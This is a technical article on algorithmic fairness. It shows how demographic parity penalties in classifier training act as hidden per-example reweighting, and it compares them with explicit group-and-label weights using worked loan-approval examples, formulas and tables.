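# Demographic parity penalties as hidden reweighting: how they act when groups have different base rates, and how they compare with explicit weights

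## Demographic parity, base rates and weighted training

A demographic parity penalty is a term that designers add to a machine-learning model's training objective so that the model gives positive predictions to different groups, such as men and women, at similar rates. It is a standard tool of algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning that studies how automated decisions about loans, jobs or medical care affect different groups. How the penalty acts depends on whether the outcome is more common in one group than another. If one group repays its loans more often, equal approval rates conflict with accurate predictions, and the penalty in effect makes some training examples count for more and others for less. Designers can also weight the examples explicitly.

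### Average loss and weights

A classifier takes facts about a person, such as income and payment history, and puts out a score s between 0 and 1: the estimated probability that the outcome is positive, for instance that an applicant repays. A cut-off, usually 0.5, turns the score into a yes or a no. Training starts from n past cases with a recorded outcome y, which is 1 or 0. The designer picks a loss function ℓ, which measures how bad a score is given what happened, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss as small as possible:

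$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(s_i, y_i)$$

The usual choice is the log loss, which equals −log s for a positive outcome and −log(1 − s) for a negative one. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the applicant repays and 2.30 if the applicant defaults.

Weighting an example means multiplying its loss by a number w before taking the average. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the objective as adding a second copy of the example, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting it. Weighting changes how much an error on a person counts, but not the person's features or outcome. Weights can also be applied when counting mistakes directly. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses a weighted classification error in which a mistake on example i counts W_i times.

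If a model must give everybody the same score, its log loss is lowest when that score equals the share of positive outcomes in the data. Weighting the examples changes the best score to the weighted share of positive outcomes.

### Base rates, selection rates and the parity gap

Suppose a dataset records whether each of 1,000 loan applicants repaid. Group A has 200 applicants, of whom 60 repaid, and group B has 800, of whom 400 repaid. A group's base rate, written π, is the share of its members whose recorded outcome is positive. The base rate is 30% in A, 50% in B and 46% overall.

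The selection rate, r, is the share of a group that the model predicts positive. Agarwal and colleagues note that US employment guidelines use the term in the "four-fifths rule", under which every group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Demographic parity is stricter, requiring the same selection rate in every group. The parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. With more than two groups, a common summary is the largest difference between any pair. In a made-up hiring example in the online tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics*, a model selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, so the gap is about 12 percentage points.

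This definition does not use recorded outcomes, so an auditor can check parity without knowing who would have repaid. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this practical advantage as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted the measure. But a perfectly accurate model would approve exactly the 60 people in A and the 400 in B who repaid, giving selection rates of 30% and 50% and a parity gap of 20 points. Any model that reaches parity on these applicants must therefore make mistakes, which Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), count as a serious flaw of the criterion.

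The gap remains in real, imperfect models. When an ordinary logistic regression is trained on the log loss with group membership among its inputs, its average score in each group equals that group's base rate, so its average scores in A and B also differ by 20 points. Applying a cut-off can widen the difference. In simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), the base rates were 7% in a minority group and 10% in the majority, but the selection rates of a logistic regression differed by 3.8 points.

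### A penalty, a group weight and a group-and-label weight

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) defines the demographic parity gap for both the labels in a data set and a classifier's predictions. Its toy data set has ten job applicants, with four of five men and two of five women accepted, so the labels have a gap of 40 percentage points before anyone trains a model. A penalty acts on the gap in the predictions, while weights act on the data.

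In its common form the penalised objective is

$$L + \lambda\,\lvert \bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B \rvert$$

where the barred terms are the mean scores in each group and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) multiplies the average loss by 1 − λ as well, which changes the scale of λ and little else. Mean scores stand in for selection rates because training algorithms follow slopes. A selection rate stays flat until somebody's score crosses the cut-off and then jumps, so it gives the algorithm no direction to move in. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses this version for models that sort pixels into foreground and background. Its penalty is the absolute difference in mean predicted probability between groups, recomputed on every small batch of training data with no cut-off applied.

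The gap in mean scores can be a poor stand-in for the gap in selection rates. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, while everyone in group B scores 0.51. The mean scores differ by only 0.01, so the penalty is close to zero, yet at a cut-off of 0.5 the model selects half of A and all of B.

A group weight is the same for every member of a group, whatever the outcome. To make A and B count equally, a designer gives each member of A a weight of 2.5 and each member of B a weight of 0.625.

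A group-and-label weight depends on the recorded outcome too. Kamiran and Calders choose the weights so that group and outcome become statistically independent in the weighted data:

$$w(g, y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g, y)}$$

The numerator is the share of the data that would have both group g and outcome y if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has both. For people in A who repaid, the weight is 0.20 × 0.46 / 0.06, or about 1.53.

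| Group and outcome | Applicants | Group weight | Weighted count | Group-and-label weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 60 | 2.5 | 150 | 1.53 | 92 |
| A, defaulted | 140 | 2.5 | 350 | 0.77 | 108 |
| B, repaid | 400 | 0.625 | 250 | 0.92 | 368 |
| B, defaulted | 400 | 0.625 | 250 | 1.08 | 432 |

Weighting by group changes how much A counts in total but leaves its base rate at 30%. Weighting by group and label keeps A's total weight at 200 and raises its weighted base rate to 46%, which is also B's weighted base rate. People confuse the two because both are called "reweighting" and both, in a case like this one, raise the weight of a small group's positive examples.

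Software names can also confuse readers. The "Reweighing" function in AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, sets a weight for each combination of group and label, but a reader could easily think it just gives a small group more weight. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) state formally that balancing the data jointly on group and label, by the formula above, makes the two independent, while balancing the groups alone does not.

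Weighting by group alone can have almost no effect even when weighting by group and label together has a large one. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, trained models to guess a person's profession from a short biography and measured how far the models' success at recognising each profession differed between men and women. Without any correction, the difference was 16.0 points and accuracy was 82.3%. Balancing the sexes alone reduced the difference only to 15.6 points and left accuracy unchanged. Balancing every combination of sex and profession reduced the difference to 7.4 points and accuracy to 74.7%. This difference is not the parity gap, and the joint scheme goes further than Kamiran and Calders's formula because it also makes rare professions count as much as common ones, which probably explains part of the lost accuracy.

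Even weights based on both group and label do not guarantee parity in a model's predictions. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) imposes fairness conditions on training weights and calls these conditions a "reweighting surrogate" because they constrain a weighted average over training examples rather than the classifier's predictions directly. If a model used only group membership, the weights in the table would lead it to score everyone 0.46, which satisfies parity. With informative features, parity is no longer guaranteed. When Ionescu and colleagues applied the same formula in their simulations, the gap in selection rates fell only by about half, for example from 4.1 to 2.1 points when the minority had the higher base rate. A designer computes such weights once, before training, whereas a penalty responds to the model's current gap at every step.

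### Group size and base rate are separate things

In the loan example, the smaller group also has the lower base rate. Group size and base rate are independent, though discussions of fairness often conflate them. Here, "minority" means the group with fewer training examples, whatever its base rate, and p is its share of the data.

Benchmark data sets contain both patterns. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) report in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* that men are the minority in a US census data set from the 1990s, at 48%, and have the higher base rate, with 10.03% earning more than $50,000 against 2.51% of women. In the German credit data, people aged 25 or under are 19% of the sample, and the bank classed 42.1% of them as bad risks, against 27.2% of older customers. This minority has the higher base rate if the designer calls "bad risk" the positive label, but the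 lower one, at 57.9% against 72.8%, if the positive label is "good risk".

Base rates determine whether an intervention raises or lowers each group's selection rate, and group sizes affect by how much. Bringing selection rates closer together raises the rate for a minority with a low base rate and lowers it for a minority with a high one. A lower selection rate means fewer approvals in lending and more missed patients in medical screening. Ionescu and colleagues designed their simulations to separate the two factors. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the data and had a base rate of about 7%, 10% or 13.5%, against 10% in group B. Their real-world example of a minority with the lower base rate is mortgage approval. Their example of a minority with the higher rate is postpartum depression, though they warn that researchers dispute whether its true rate differs by race and ethnicity.

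### The claim and the meanings of "efficient"

*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) sorts many of the existing methods for training fair models into those that reweight underrepresented groups and those that add a fairness term to the objective. The claim at issue is that this distinction is largely illusory for demographic parity, because a parity penalty is itself a reweighting. On this view, the weights are hidden because the designer sets λ and never sees them, and explicit weights could achieve the same effect less wastefully.

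The description of parity penalties as "hidden reweighting" has a sound mathematical basis. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates a 2018 result by Menon and Williamson that limiting the parity gap is equivalent to adding a second term to the objective that weights different kinds of mistake differently. Whether the penalties are wasteful is harder to say, because it depends on the goal. A method can be efficient in the parity it gains per added error, the accuracy it delivers for the minority, or the control it gives the designer.

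Parity per error added is the easiest to define exactly. Kamiran and Calders say that one classifier dominates another if it is at least as accurate and its gap is no larger. The models that no other model beats in this way form the accuracy-parity frontier, where error cannot fall unless the gap widens. They also show that, starting from a perfect model, each point taken off the gap lowers accuracy by the smaller group's share of the data. For the loan applicants that is 0.2 points of accuracy per point of gap, or 4 points to close the whole 20. The lender adds the fewest errors by approving 40 people in A who will default, which lifts A's selection rate to 50%. If it can make only 460 loans, it must approve 32 defaulters in A and turn away 32 good borrowers in B. Both selection rates are then 46%, with 64 errors instead of 40.

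The option with fewer total errors can still be less accurate for the minority. Its 40 errors all fall on group A, whose accuracy drops from 100% to 80%, compared with 84% under the other option. Overall accuracy is a bad guide here because A is only a fifth of the data, so a 1.25-point fall in B's error cancels out a 5-point rise in A's. Ionescu and colleagues saw a similar effect, with overall accuracy changing by less than 0.1 points while missed cases shifted from one group to the other. Some related research therefore scores models by their accuracy on the group where it is lowest. By this measure, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that simply balancing groups and classes matched far more complex methods.

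The designer's control is the least precise of the three. It covers both knowing what has changed and being able to reach a chosen result, and a method can offer one without the other. The weights in the table follow from four counts, anybody can inspect them, and they need no tuning. Idrissi and colleagues likewise list faster training and the absence of extra settings among the advantages of balancing. But a designer who needs a parity gap below 5 points can raise λ, retrain and measure until the gap is small enough, while the weights in the table have no setting to adjust and may leave the gap well above the target.

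## How a parity penalty changes the weight of each training example

If training minimises the number of mistakes, a parity penalty reweights each example according to only the person's group, the recorded outcome and the strength of the penalty. Under the smooth penalties that designers use with logistic regression and neural networks, the weights also depend on each person's current score, so they change during training. Both sides of the debate over penalties and explicit weights accept this arithmetic but disagree about its implications.

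### A price on positive predictions

Agarwal and colleagues start from a constraint: among the classifiers with equal selection rates, find the one that makes the fewest mistakes. The standard way to handle a constraint is to turn it into a price. The designer adds the parity gap to the objective, multiplied by a number known as a Lagrange multiplier, here written μ:

$$\text{error} + \mu\,(r_B - r_A)$$

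When μ is 0, a gap adds no penalty. As μ rises, the best classifier has a smaller gap but is somewhat less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues search for the right penalties by alternately training a classifier with the current penalties and raising the penalty for any constraint it violates. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers trained along the way, because a mixture can reach better combinations of accuracy and parity than any single classifier.

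The same analysis covers penalties because, as Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, every penalised model has a constrained counterpart with the same solution. A designer who uses a penalty decides how much accuracy a given reduction in the gap is worth, rather than setting the largest acceptable gap, as with a constraint.

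The price on the gap becomes a price on each approval. Group A has 200 applicants, so approving one more of them raises A's selection rate by 0.5 points. Group B has 800, so one more approval raises its rate by only 0.125 points. The same μ therefore bears four times as heavily on a person in A. If one mistake costs 1, each approval carries an extra cost δ:

$$\delta_A = -\frac{\mu}{p_A}, \qquad \delta_B = +\frac{\mu}{p_B}, \qquad p_A\,\delta_A + p_B\,\delta_B = 0$$

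where p is each group's share of the data. With μ = 0.08, δ is −0.4 in A and +0.1 in B. Approving somebody in A earns a discount worth 0.4 of a mistake, and approving somebody in B costs an extra 0.1. The last equation holds because approving everybody leaves no gap, so the discounts and surcharges must then cancel.

Agarwal and colleagues derive the equation from a more general set-up, in which each group has its own multiplier for departing from the overall selection rate. With two groups, one of those multipliers is redundant. For example, multipliers of −0.08 for A and 0.08 for B give the same adjustments as −0.1 and 0. A designer can therefore try values of δ for one group and calculate the other group's value.

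The adjustments use the group recorded in the training data, so they also affect a group-blind model. Such a model must treat people with the same features alike, so the penalty acts through their average adjustment. If half of the applicants with a certain income and payment history belong to A, the average is −0.15, and the penalty favours approving all of them. If 20% belong to A, as in the data as a whole, the average is zero and the penalty has no effect on them. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* gives the general formula, in which the adjustment is proportional to the difference between the probability that a person with those features belongs to the group and the group's share of the population.

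### From costs to weights

Rejecting an applicant in A who repaid is a mistake and gives a loss of 1, while approving them gives a loss of −0.4. The classifier has to do one or the other, so only the difference between the two losses matters, and this difference is the example's weight, here 1.4. For an applicant in A who defaulted, rejecting gives a loss of 0 and approving gives a loss of 1 − 0.4, so the weight is 0.6.

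| Group and outcome | Applicants | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 60 | −0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 84 |
| A, defaulted | 140 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 84 |
| B, repaid | 400 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 360 |
| B, defaulted | 400 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 440 |

*OmniFair* (2021), which describes a system for adding fairness constraints to any learning algorithm, derives the same weights differently. A group's selection rate rises with each positive the classifier gets right and falls with each negative it gets right. Apart from a constant, the selection rate is therefore a weighted count of correct predictions, and adding it to accuracy gives another weighted count. The weights are 1 ± λN/|g|, where N is the number of examples and |g| is the size of the group. At λ = 0.08, this gives the four weights in the table.

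For a classifier that counts mistakes, the parity penalty is therefore literally a reweighting, with one weight for each combination of group and label. These weights differ from the ones Kamiran and Calders proposed. The penalty moves the two weights in a group by equal amounts in opposite directions, so in A one rises by 0.4 and the other falls by 0.4. Kamiran and Calders's formula raises one by 0.53 and lowers the other by 0.23. Agarwal and colleagues remark in a footnote that their method can reproduce Kamiran and Calders's weights, but only when it enforces equalized odds, which requires equal selection rates among people with the same recorded outcome. The best-known explicit weights for parity thus have the form of a penalty for a different criterion. Kamiran and Calders's weights also equalise the groups' weighted base rates, whereas the penalty's weights in the table above reverse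 the order of the groups, giving A a rate of 50% and B a rate of 45%.

The reduced weight on A's defaulters comes from the parity criterion itself. Demographic parity counts all approvals alike, so a parity penalty reduces the loss for approving A's defaulters as well as increasing the loss for rejecting A's repayers. Nakamoto and colleagues apply the same method to patients with chronic kidney disease, but they penalise gaps in the true positive rate, which is the share the model flags among patients who progress to kidney failure. Their formula gives every patient who does not progress a weight of exactly 1, because the true positive rate does not include those patients.

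Weights have no effect on a model that makes no mistakes, because its weighted error is zero whatever the weights. If income and payment history revealed exactly who would repay, a parity penalty with μ below 0.2 would leave the perfect classifier in place and the gap at 20 points. At μ = 0.2, δ for A reaches −1, and approving a defaulter in A no longer adds to the weighted error. This matches Kamiran and Calders's result that a perfect model loses 0.2 points of accuracy for each point the gap shrinks.

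Above that level, weights alone no longer describe the penalty's effect. Suppose μ is 0.24, which makes δ −1.2 in A and +0.3 in B. Approving a defaulter in A now gives a loss of 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, while rejecting one gives a loss of 0, so approval has the lower loss. No positive weight on the original label could make this mistake preferable to the correct decision. Agarwal and colleagues therefore label each example with whichever prediction has the lower loss and weight it by the difference between the two losses. The defaulter enters the training data as somebody who repaid, with a weight of 0.2. Jung and colleagues describe the method as reweighting combined with relabelling.

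Some labels in a group flip once μ exceeds the group's share of the data. In A, the labels of people who did not repay turn positive above μ = 0.2, while in B the labels of people who repaid turn negative only above μ = 0.8. Such strong penalties are unnecessary for a group-aware model. At μ = 0.24, every label in A is positive, and the model would approve all 200 applicants there.

A group-blind model can need flipped labels because its features may separate the groups only weakly. Suppose the share of A among people with the same features ranges from 15% to 25%. With μ at 0.24, the average adjustment ranges from +0.075 to −0.075. This correction is mild, even though every defaulter in A has a flipped label. Fixed positive weights on the original labels cannot reproduce this case.

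### The minority's total weight

In the loan example, the parity penalty reduces the minority's total weight, although such penalties are commonly described as increasing it. The 60 people in group A who repaid now count as 84, and the 140 who defaulted also count as 84, so the group's total falls from 200 to 168, an average weight of 0.84 per person. Group B's total stays at 800 because its base rate is exactly one half, which makes the gains and losses cancel. A's share of the total weight drops from 20% to 17.4%.

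The reason is that most people in A defaulted, and the penalty takes weight away from A's defaulters. In the group with the lower base rate, the average weight is

$$\pi(1+\lvert\delta\rvert) + (1-\pi)(1-\lvert\delta\rvert) = 1 + \lvert\delta\rvert\,(2\pi - 1)$$

which is above 1 only if the group's base rate π is above one half. In the group with the higher base rate the signs reverse, and the average is above 1 only if π is below one half.

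| The minority's base rate | Weight of its positives | Weight of its negatives | Its total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than the majority's, below 50% | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Lower than the majority's, above 50% | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Higher than the majority's, below 50% | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Higher than the majority's, above 50% | Falls | Rises | Falls |

A group's total weight does not change when its base rate is exactly 50%. The rule applies to a group's total weight, not to its share of the data set's weight. The weight of the whole data set always falls, by 2μ times the difference in base rates, so a minority with a base rate slightly below 50% can lose weight and still gain a little in share.

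In the German credit data, for example, 57.9% of customers aged 25 or under were good risks, and with μ at 0.08 their average weight rises to about 1.07. The result is the same if the designer calls "bad risk" the positive outcome, because that swaps both the labels and the order of the base rates.

A penalty can raise a group's total weight and still hurt the people the designer wants to help. Ionescu and colleagues simulate a minority that represents postpartum depression, with 20% of the data and a base rate of 13.5%. The same penalty would raise this group's average weight to 1.29, but only because the weight of people without the condition would rise to 1.4. The weight of people with the condition would fall to 0.6, so missing one of them would count for less than it would without the penalty.

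Two parts of the common description are correct. The adjustment per example is larger in the smaller group, in inverse proportion to the group's size, and the minority's positive examples gain weight if the minority has the lower base rate. But neither effect increases the minority's total weight, as a group weight above 1 does.

### A smooth penalty on average scores

Designers who penalise the gap in average scores often square it:

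$$L + \lambda\,(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B)^2$$

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* shows that replacing mistakes and selection rates with smooth functions can change which decisions are best. The table of fixed weights therefore doesn't automatically apply, and the weights have to be calculated from the slopes of the smooth functions.

Training adjusts each score through its log-odds, the logarithm of s/(1 − s). For the log loss, the slope with respect to the log-odds is s − y. For a person who repaid this is −(1 − s), which raises the score, and for a person who defaulted it is s, which lowers it. If A has the lower average score, the penalty adds to each member of A the slope

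$$-k\,s(1-s), \qquad k = \frac{2\lambda\,\lvert\text{gap}\rvert}{p_A}$$

The factor s(1 − s) appears because a change in log-odds moves a score most near 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Adding the two slopes gives

$$\text{repaid: } -(1-s)\,(1+ks) \qquad\quad \text{defaulted: } s\,\bigl(1-k(1-s)\bigr)$$

These are the ordinary slopes multiplied by 1 + ks for a positive and 1 − k(1 − s) for a negative, so these factors are the effective weights. An example with that weight in an ordinary log loss would have the same slope as it does under the penalty. In B the signs reverse, so a positive has weight 1 − ks and a negative has weight 1 + k(1 − s), and the formula for k uses B's share instead of A's.

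With λ = 0.2 and a gap of 0.2, k is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B.

| Group and outcome | Score 0.1 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| A, defaulted | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| B, repaid | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| B, defaulted | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The values of k equal the sizes of δ in the earlier example, because 2λ times the gap is 0.08, which equals μ. The fixed weights of 1.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 are now extremes that an example's weight approaches as its score nears 0 or 1. If the scores are calibrated, A's average weight is again 0.84, so the claim about the minority's total weight also fails under a smooth penalty.

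**Applicants who repaid but have very low scores gain almost no weight.** An applicant in A who repaid gets a weight of 1.04 with a score of 0.1, and 1.004 with a score of 0.01. Kamiran and Calders's formula would give both of them 1.53. The largest gains go to people who repaid and already have high scores, whom the model approves anyway. This happens because the penalty does not use recorded outcomes, so it pushes up everyone in A with a given score by the same amount, whether they repaid or defaulted. At k = 0.4, that push is 0.1 for a score of 0.5 and 0.036 for a score of 0.1 or 0.9. For the person who repaid and has a score of 0.1, the ordinary loss already pushes with a strength of 0.9, so the penalty adds only 4%. At this strength, a parity penalty does little to help a designer find overlooked good borrowers in A.

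**Under strong penalties, some weights turn negative.** If λ rises to 1 and the gap stays at 0.2, k for A becomes 2. A defaulter in A with a score of 0.1 then has an effective weight of −0.8, so training raises that person's score even though the data record a default. This is a smooth version of flipping the label. Negative weights appear first in the smaller group, A, once λ passes 0.5. They appear in B only once λ passes 2, and there they fall on people who repaid.

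The rise in the defaulter's score is limited. At k = 2, the effective weight returns to zero when the score reaches 0.5, and above that point the ordinary loss outweighs the penalty. Copying −0.8 into a training program as a fixed weight would remove this limit. A defaulter's log loss grows without bound as the score nears 1, so training could keep lowering the negatively weighted loss indefinitely. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by flipping the label and using a positive weight.

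Negative weights also arise under other fairness criteria. Jung and colleagues penalise differences in accuracy between groups within each recorded class, and show that this penalty is equivalent to weighting the groups' losses. With two groups, the weights are ½ + ½√ρ for the group with the higher loss and ½ − ½√ρ for the other, where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Once ρ exceeds 1, the second weight is negative, so the objective improves when the model gets worse on the group with the lower loss. Jung and colleagues treat these negative weights as part of the correct solution and keep them.

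**The adjustments shrink as the gap closes.** Because k is proportional to the gap, halving the gap halves every adjustment, and at exact parity all the weights are 1. But training with all weights at 1 gives the unpenalised model, which has a gap. The squared penalty therefore leaves some gap whenever the accuracy term pushes the groups apart. Suppose that keeping the groups close together requires a k of 0.4 in group A. The penalty produces that value at a gap of 0.2 when λ = 0.2, and at a gap of 0.008 when λ = 5.

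A large λ can make weights negative when the designer adds the penalty to a model that already has a gap. If the gap is 0.2 and λ = 5, k for A starts at 10, and every defaulter in A with a score below 0.9 has a negative weight until the gap shrinks. When the model is trained from scratch, the penalty changes the weights less at first, because an untrained model gives everybody similar scores. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which develops a fairness penalty for many small groups, reports that gaps are small at first and grow as the model learns to predict.

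*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) uses a squared-gap penalty as a baseline, in two versions that reflect this difficulty. One version tries a range of λ values and uses validation results to choose among those that meet the fairness limits. The other sets λ to a large value.

A penalty on the absolute gap, as in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, instead keeps k at λ/p however small the gap is, so a strong enough penalty can hold the gap at zero. The drawback is that every adjustment abruptly changes sign at full strength as soon as A's average passes B's.

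### Are the effective weights really weights?

Every parity-penalised logistic regression that finishes training with no negative effective weights makes the same predictions as one trained with explicit weights alone. When the penalised training finishes, the examples' loss gradients, each multiplied by its example's effective weight, sum to zero. If the designer records these weights, drops the penalty and trains again with the weights held fixed, the weighted gradients sum to zero at the same model. Because no weight is negative, the second training run cannot get stuck at a worse solution, so it arrives at the same predictions.

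The equivalent weighted model is of limited practical use, because the designer must train the penalised model first to learn the weights. The weights also differ from person to person within a group, so a table of four weights cannot represent them. Claims that explicit weights can replace a penalty usually concern simple weights that the designer can set in advance, which this equivalence does not cover.

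### Penalising log-odds

The baseline in *Differentiable Optimization Layers* squares the gap in average log-odds rather than average scores. The penalty then pushes every member of a group equally, because the factor s(1 − s) drops out. In A, the effective weight becomes 1 + k/(1 − s) for a positive and 1 − k/s for a negative, with the gap in k now measured in log-odds. At k = 0.4, a defaulter in A with a score of 0.1 has a weight of −3. A person in A who repaid has a weight of 1.44 at a score of 0.1 and 5 at a score of 0.9. Using log-odds instead of scores therefore changes the hidden weights far more than a moderate change in λ would.

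*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* examines a version of the penalty without the square, in which the pull on the log-odds stays constant. With the adjustments from the loan example, the best score for a member of A is the true probability plus 0.4. Somebody with a true probability of 0.5 should get 0.9, but somebody at 0.7 should get 1.1. No score can exceed 1, so training pushes that second person's log-odds up without end and the objective has no minimum. The largest usable λ for a given population depends on the people with the most extreme probabilities, and it can be zero if some have true probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

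The paper's simulation had to bound the features for this reason, which put the limit at about 1.18. With 20,000 training examples and 20 repetitions, the trained classifiers stayed close to the best achievable trade-off below the limit but moved sharply away from it above the limit. Squaring the gap removes this failure because neither the log loss nor the squared gap can be negative.

### Penalising a smoothed cut-off

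Because average scores can approximate selection rates poorly, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* replaces the cut-off with a steep S-shaped curve. The curve maps scores well above 0.5 to nearly 1 and scores well below it to nearly 0, and a setting τ controls its steepness. The average of these values stays close to the true selection rate when τ is small, and it still has a gradient that training can use.

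The paper proves that the slope is concentrated near the cut-off. The effect of one person's score on the penalty is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{-\lvert s-0.5\rvert/\tau}$$

so it dies away exponentially with distance from 0.5. The effective weights follow the same pattern. Take τ = 0.05 and keep k at 0.4, now with the gap measured in smoothed selection rates. A person in A who repaid has a weight of 2.0 at a score of 0.5, about 1.34 at 0.4, and 1.0003 at 0.1. For a person in A who defaulted the weights at those scores are 0, about 0.50 and 0.998. The penalty reweights borderline cases heavily and leaves almost everybody else alone.

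This concentrates the change on people whose decisions a small change in score can flip. Moving a score from 0.48 to 0.52 helps narrow the gap in decisions, but moving one from 0.10 to 0.14 does not. The experiments in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* fit this reasoning. They compared the paper's method with a version that penalised raw scores without smoothing. On US census income data with 4,522 training examples and 228 overlapping subgroups, the raw-score version had a higher log loss at the same low level of unfairness, about 0.57 against 0.43 with smoothing. On data about reoffending, the difference in log loss was only 0.01 to 0.02.

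Those figures are for gaps in true positive rates. For demographic parity, the paper reports that its full method also beat a squared penalty applied to raw scores. This held on all three data sets, most clearly on the census data. The paper attributes the improvement to the smoothing, but the full method has other components, so the comparison does not isolate the smoothing's effect.

Because the push is concentrated near the cut-off, hardly anyone receives it if nearly everyone in A has a score around 0.1, and the gap can then persist at a λ that would look large for a penalty on average scores. Making τ bigger spreads the push more widely, but the penalty then matches the selection rate less closely. The people whom the model misses most badly also gain even less weight than under a penalty on average scores. The person in A who repaid and has a score of 0.1 has a weight of 1.04 under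 that penalty, but a weight indistinguishable from 1 under this one.

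## The case for explicit weights

A creditworthy applicant whom the model scores at 0.1 gains almost nothing from a parity penalty, but supporters of explicit weights think this applicant should gain the most. They argue that weights give the designer more control, because anybody can read them and work out their effect in advance. They also expect fewer errors for the same gain in parity, because every training example still pushes the model towards its recorded outcome.

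### Changing the weights instead of the labels

Kamiran and Calders arrived at their formula while looking for a gentler way to change training data. Another of their methods, "massaging", relabels people until the groups have equal base rates. With a 20-point difference in base rates, the number of pairs to relabel among the loan applicants is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 200 \times 800}{1000} = 32$$

The lender would record 32 defaulters in A as having repaid and 32 repayers in B as having defaulted, choosing the people whose scores are closest to the cut-off. Kamiran and Calders call this approach intrusive. Their weights equalise the base rates without changing any of the 1,000 records. Repayers and defaulters get weights of 1.53 and 0.77 in A, and 0.92 and 1.08 in B.

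The weights also leave each group's total unchanged, whatever the base rates. Summing a group's weighted shares over the two outcomes shows why:

$$P(g,1)\,w(g,1) + P(g,0)\,w(g,0) = P(g)\,P(1) + P(g)\,P(0) = P(g)$$

Unlike the parity penalty, which reduced A's total, these weights only move influence from A's defaulters to A's repayers.

Because the weights depend only on counts, a designer can use them with any learning algorithm that accepts weights. AIF360 calculates them in a preprocessing step, before the model is trained. For algorithms that do not accept weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data instead. In group A, this means drawing about 92 cases, with repeats, from the 60 repayers and about 108 from the 140 defaulters. They also propose "preferential sampling", which duplicates and removes the cases nearest the cut-off, so the change falls mainly on borderline people, as it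 does with a penalty on a smoothed cut-off.

### A shift the designer can calculate in advance

The effect of these weights is easiest to predict for a logistic regression that includes group membership among its inputs. Among people in group g with the same features, the weights multiply the odds of a positive outcome by w(g,1)/w(g,0). The group's share of the data cancels out of this ratio, leaving the overall odds divided by the group's own odds. Taking logarithms gives

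$$\text{shift}_g = \log\frac{w(g,1)}{w(g,0)} = \operatorname{logit}(\pi) - \operatorname{logit}(\pi_g)$$

where logit means log-odds, π is the overall rate and π_g is the group's base rate. For A the shift is −0.16 − (−0.85), or +0.69. For B it is −0.16 − 0, or −0.16.

If the model is correctly specified, the true log-odds are a linear function of the features plus a constant for each group. With plenty of data, the explicit weights then change only the two constants. The coefficients on income and payment history stay the same, so applicants keep their ranking within each group.

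| True probability | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The scores no longer equal the true probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model approves applicants whose true probability is above about 33% in group A and 54% in group B. The designer can calculate this from four counts before training. The designer can infer much less from a penalty strength of λ = 0.2, because the resulting adjustment depends on the gap that remains after training.

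Kamiran and Calders wanted a group-blind model, partly because using the group in decisions can create legal problems. The calculation is more complicated for such a model because the shift for a given set of features depends on the mix of people from A and B who have them. If people in A and B with those features are equally likely to repay, the shift is about +0.28 when half of them belong to A and +0.02 when 20% do.

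A predictable shift does not guarantee parity, even when the logistic model is correct. In one condition of the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, members of the minority had log-odds 0.7 higher than other people with the same features. The base rates, 13.5% and 10%, differed by only 0.34 in log-odds because risks varied so widely within each group. The weights therefore canceled 0.34 of the 0.7 difference and left 0.36. This helps explain why they closed only about half of the gap in selection rates. Part of that reduction came from more missed cases in the minority.

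Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, prove that a model trained with the same formula satisfies a different fairness criterion, separation, on its training data if a person's features reveal nothing about their group once the outcome is known. Separation is the general form of equalized odds. A model can satisfy it and still have a large parity gap. If a model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, it selects 38% of A and 50% of B.

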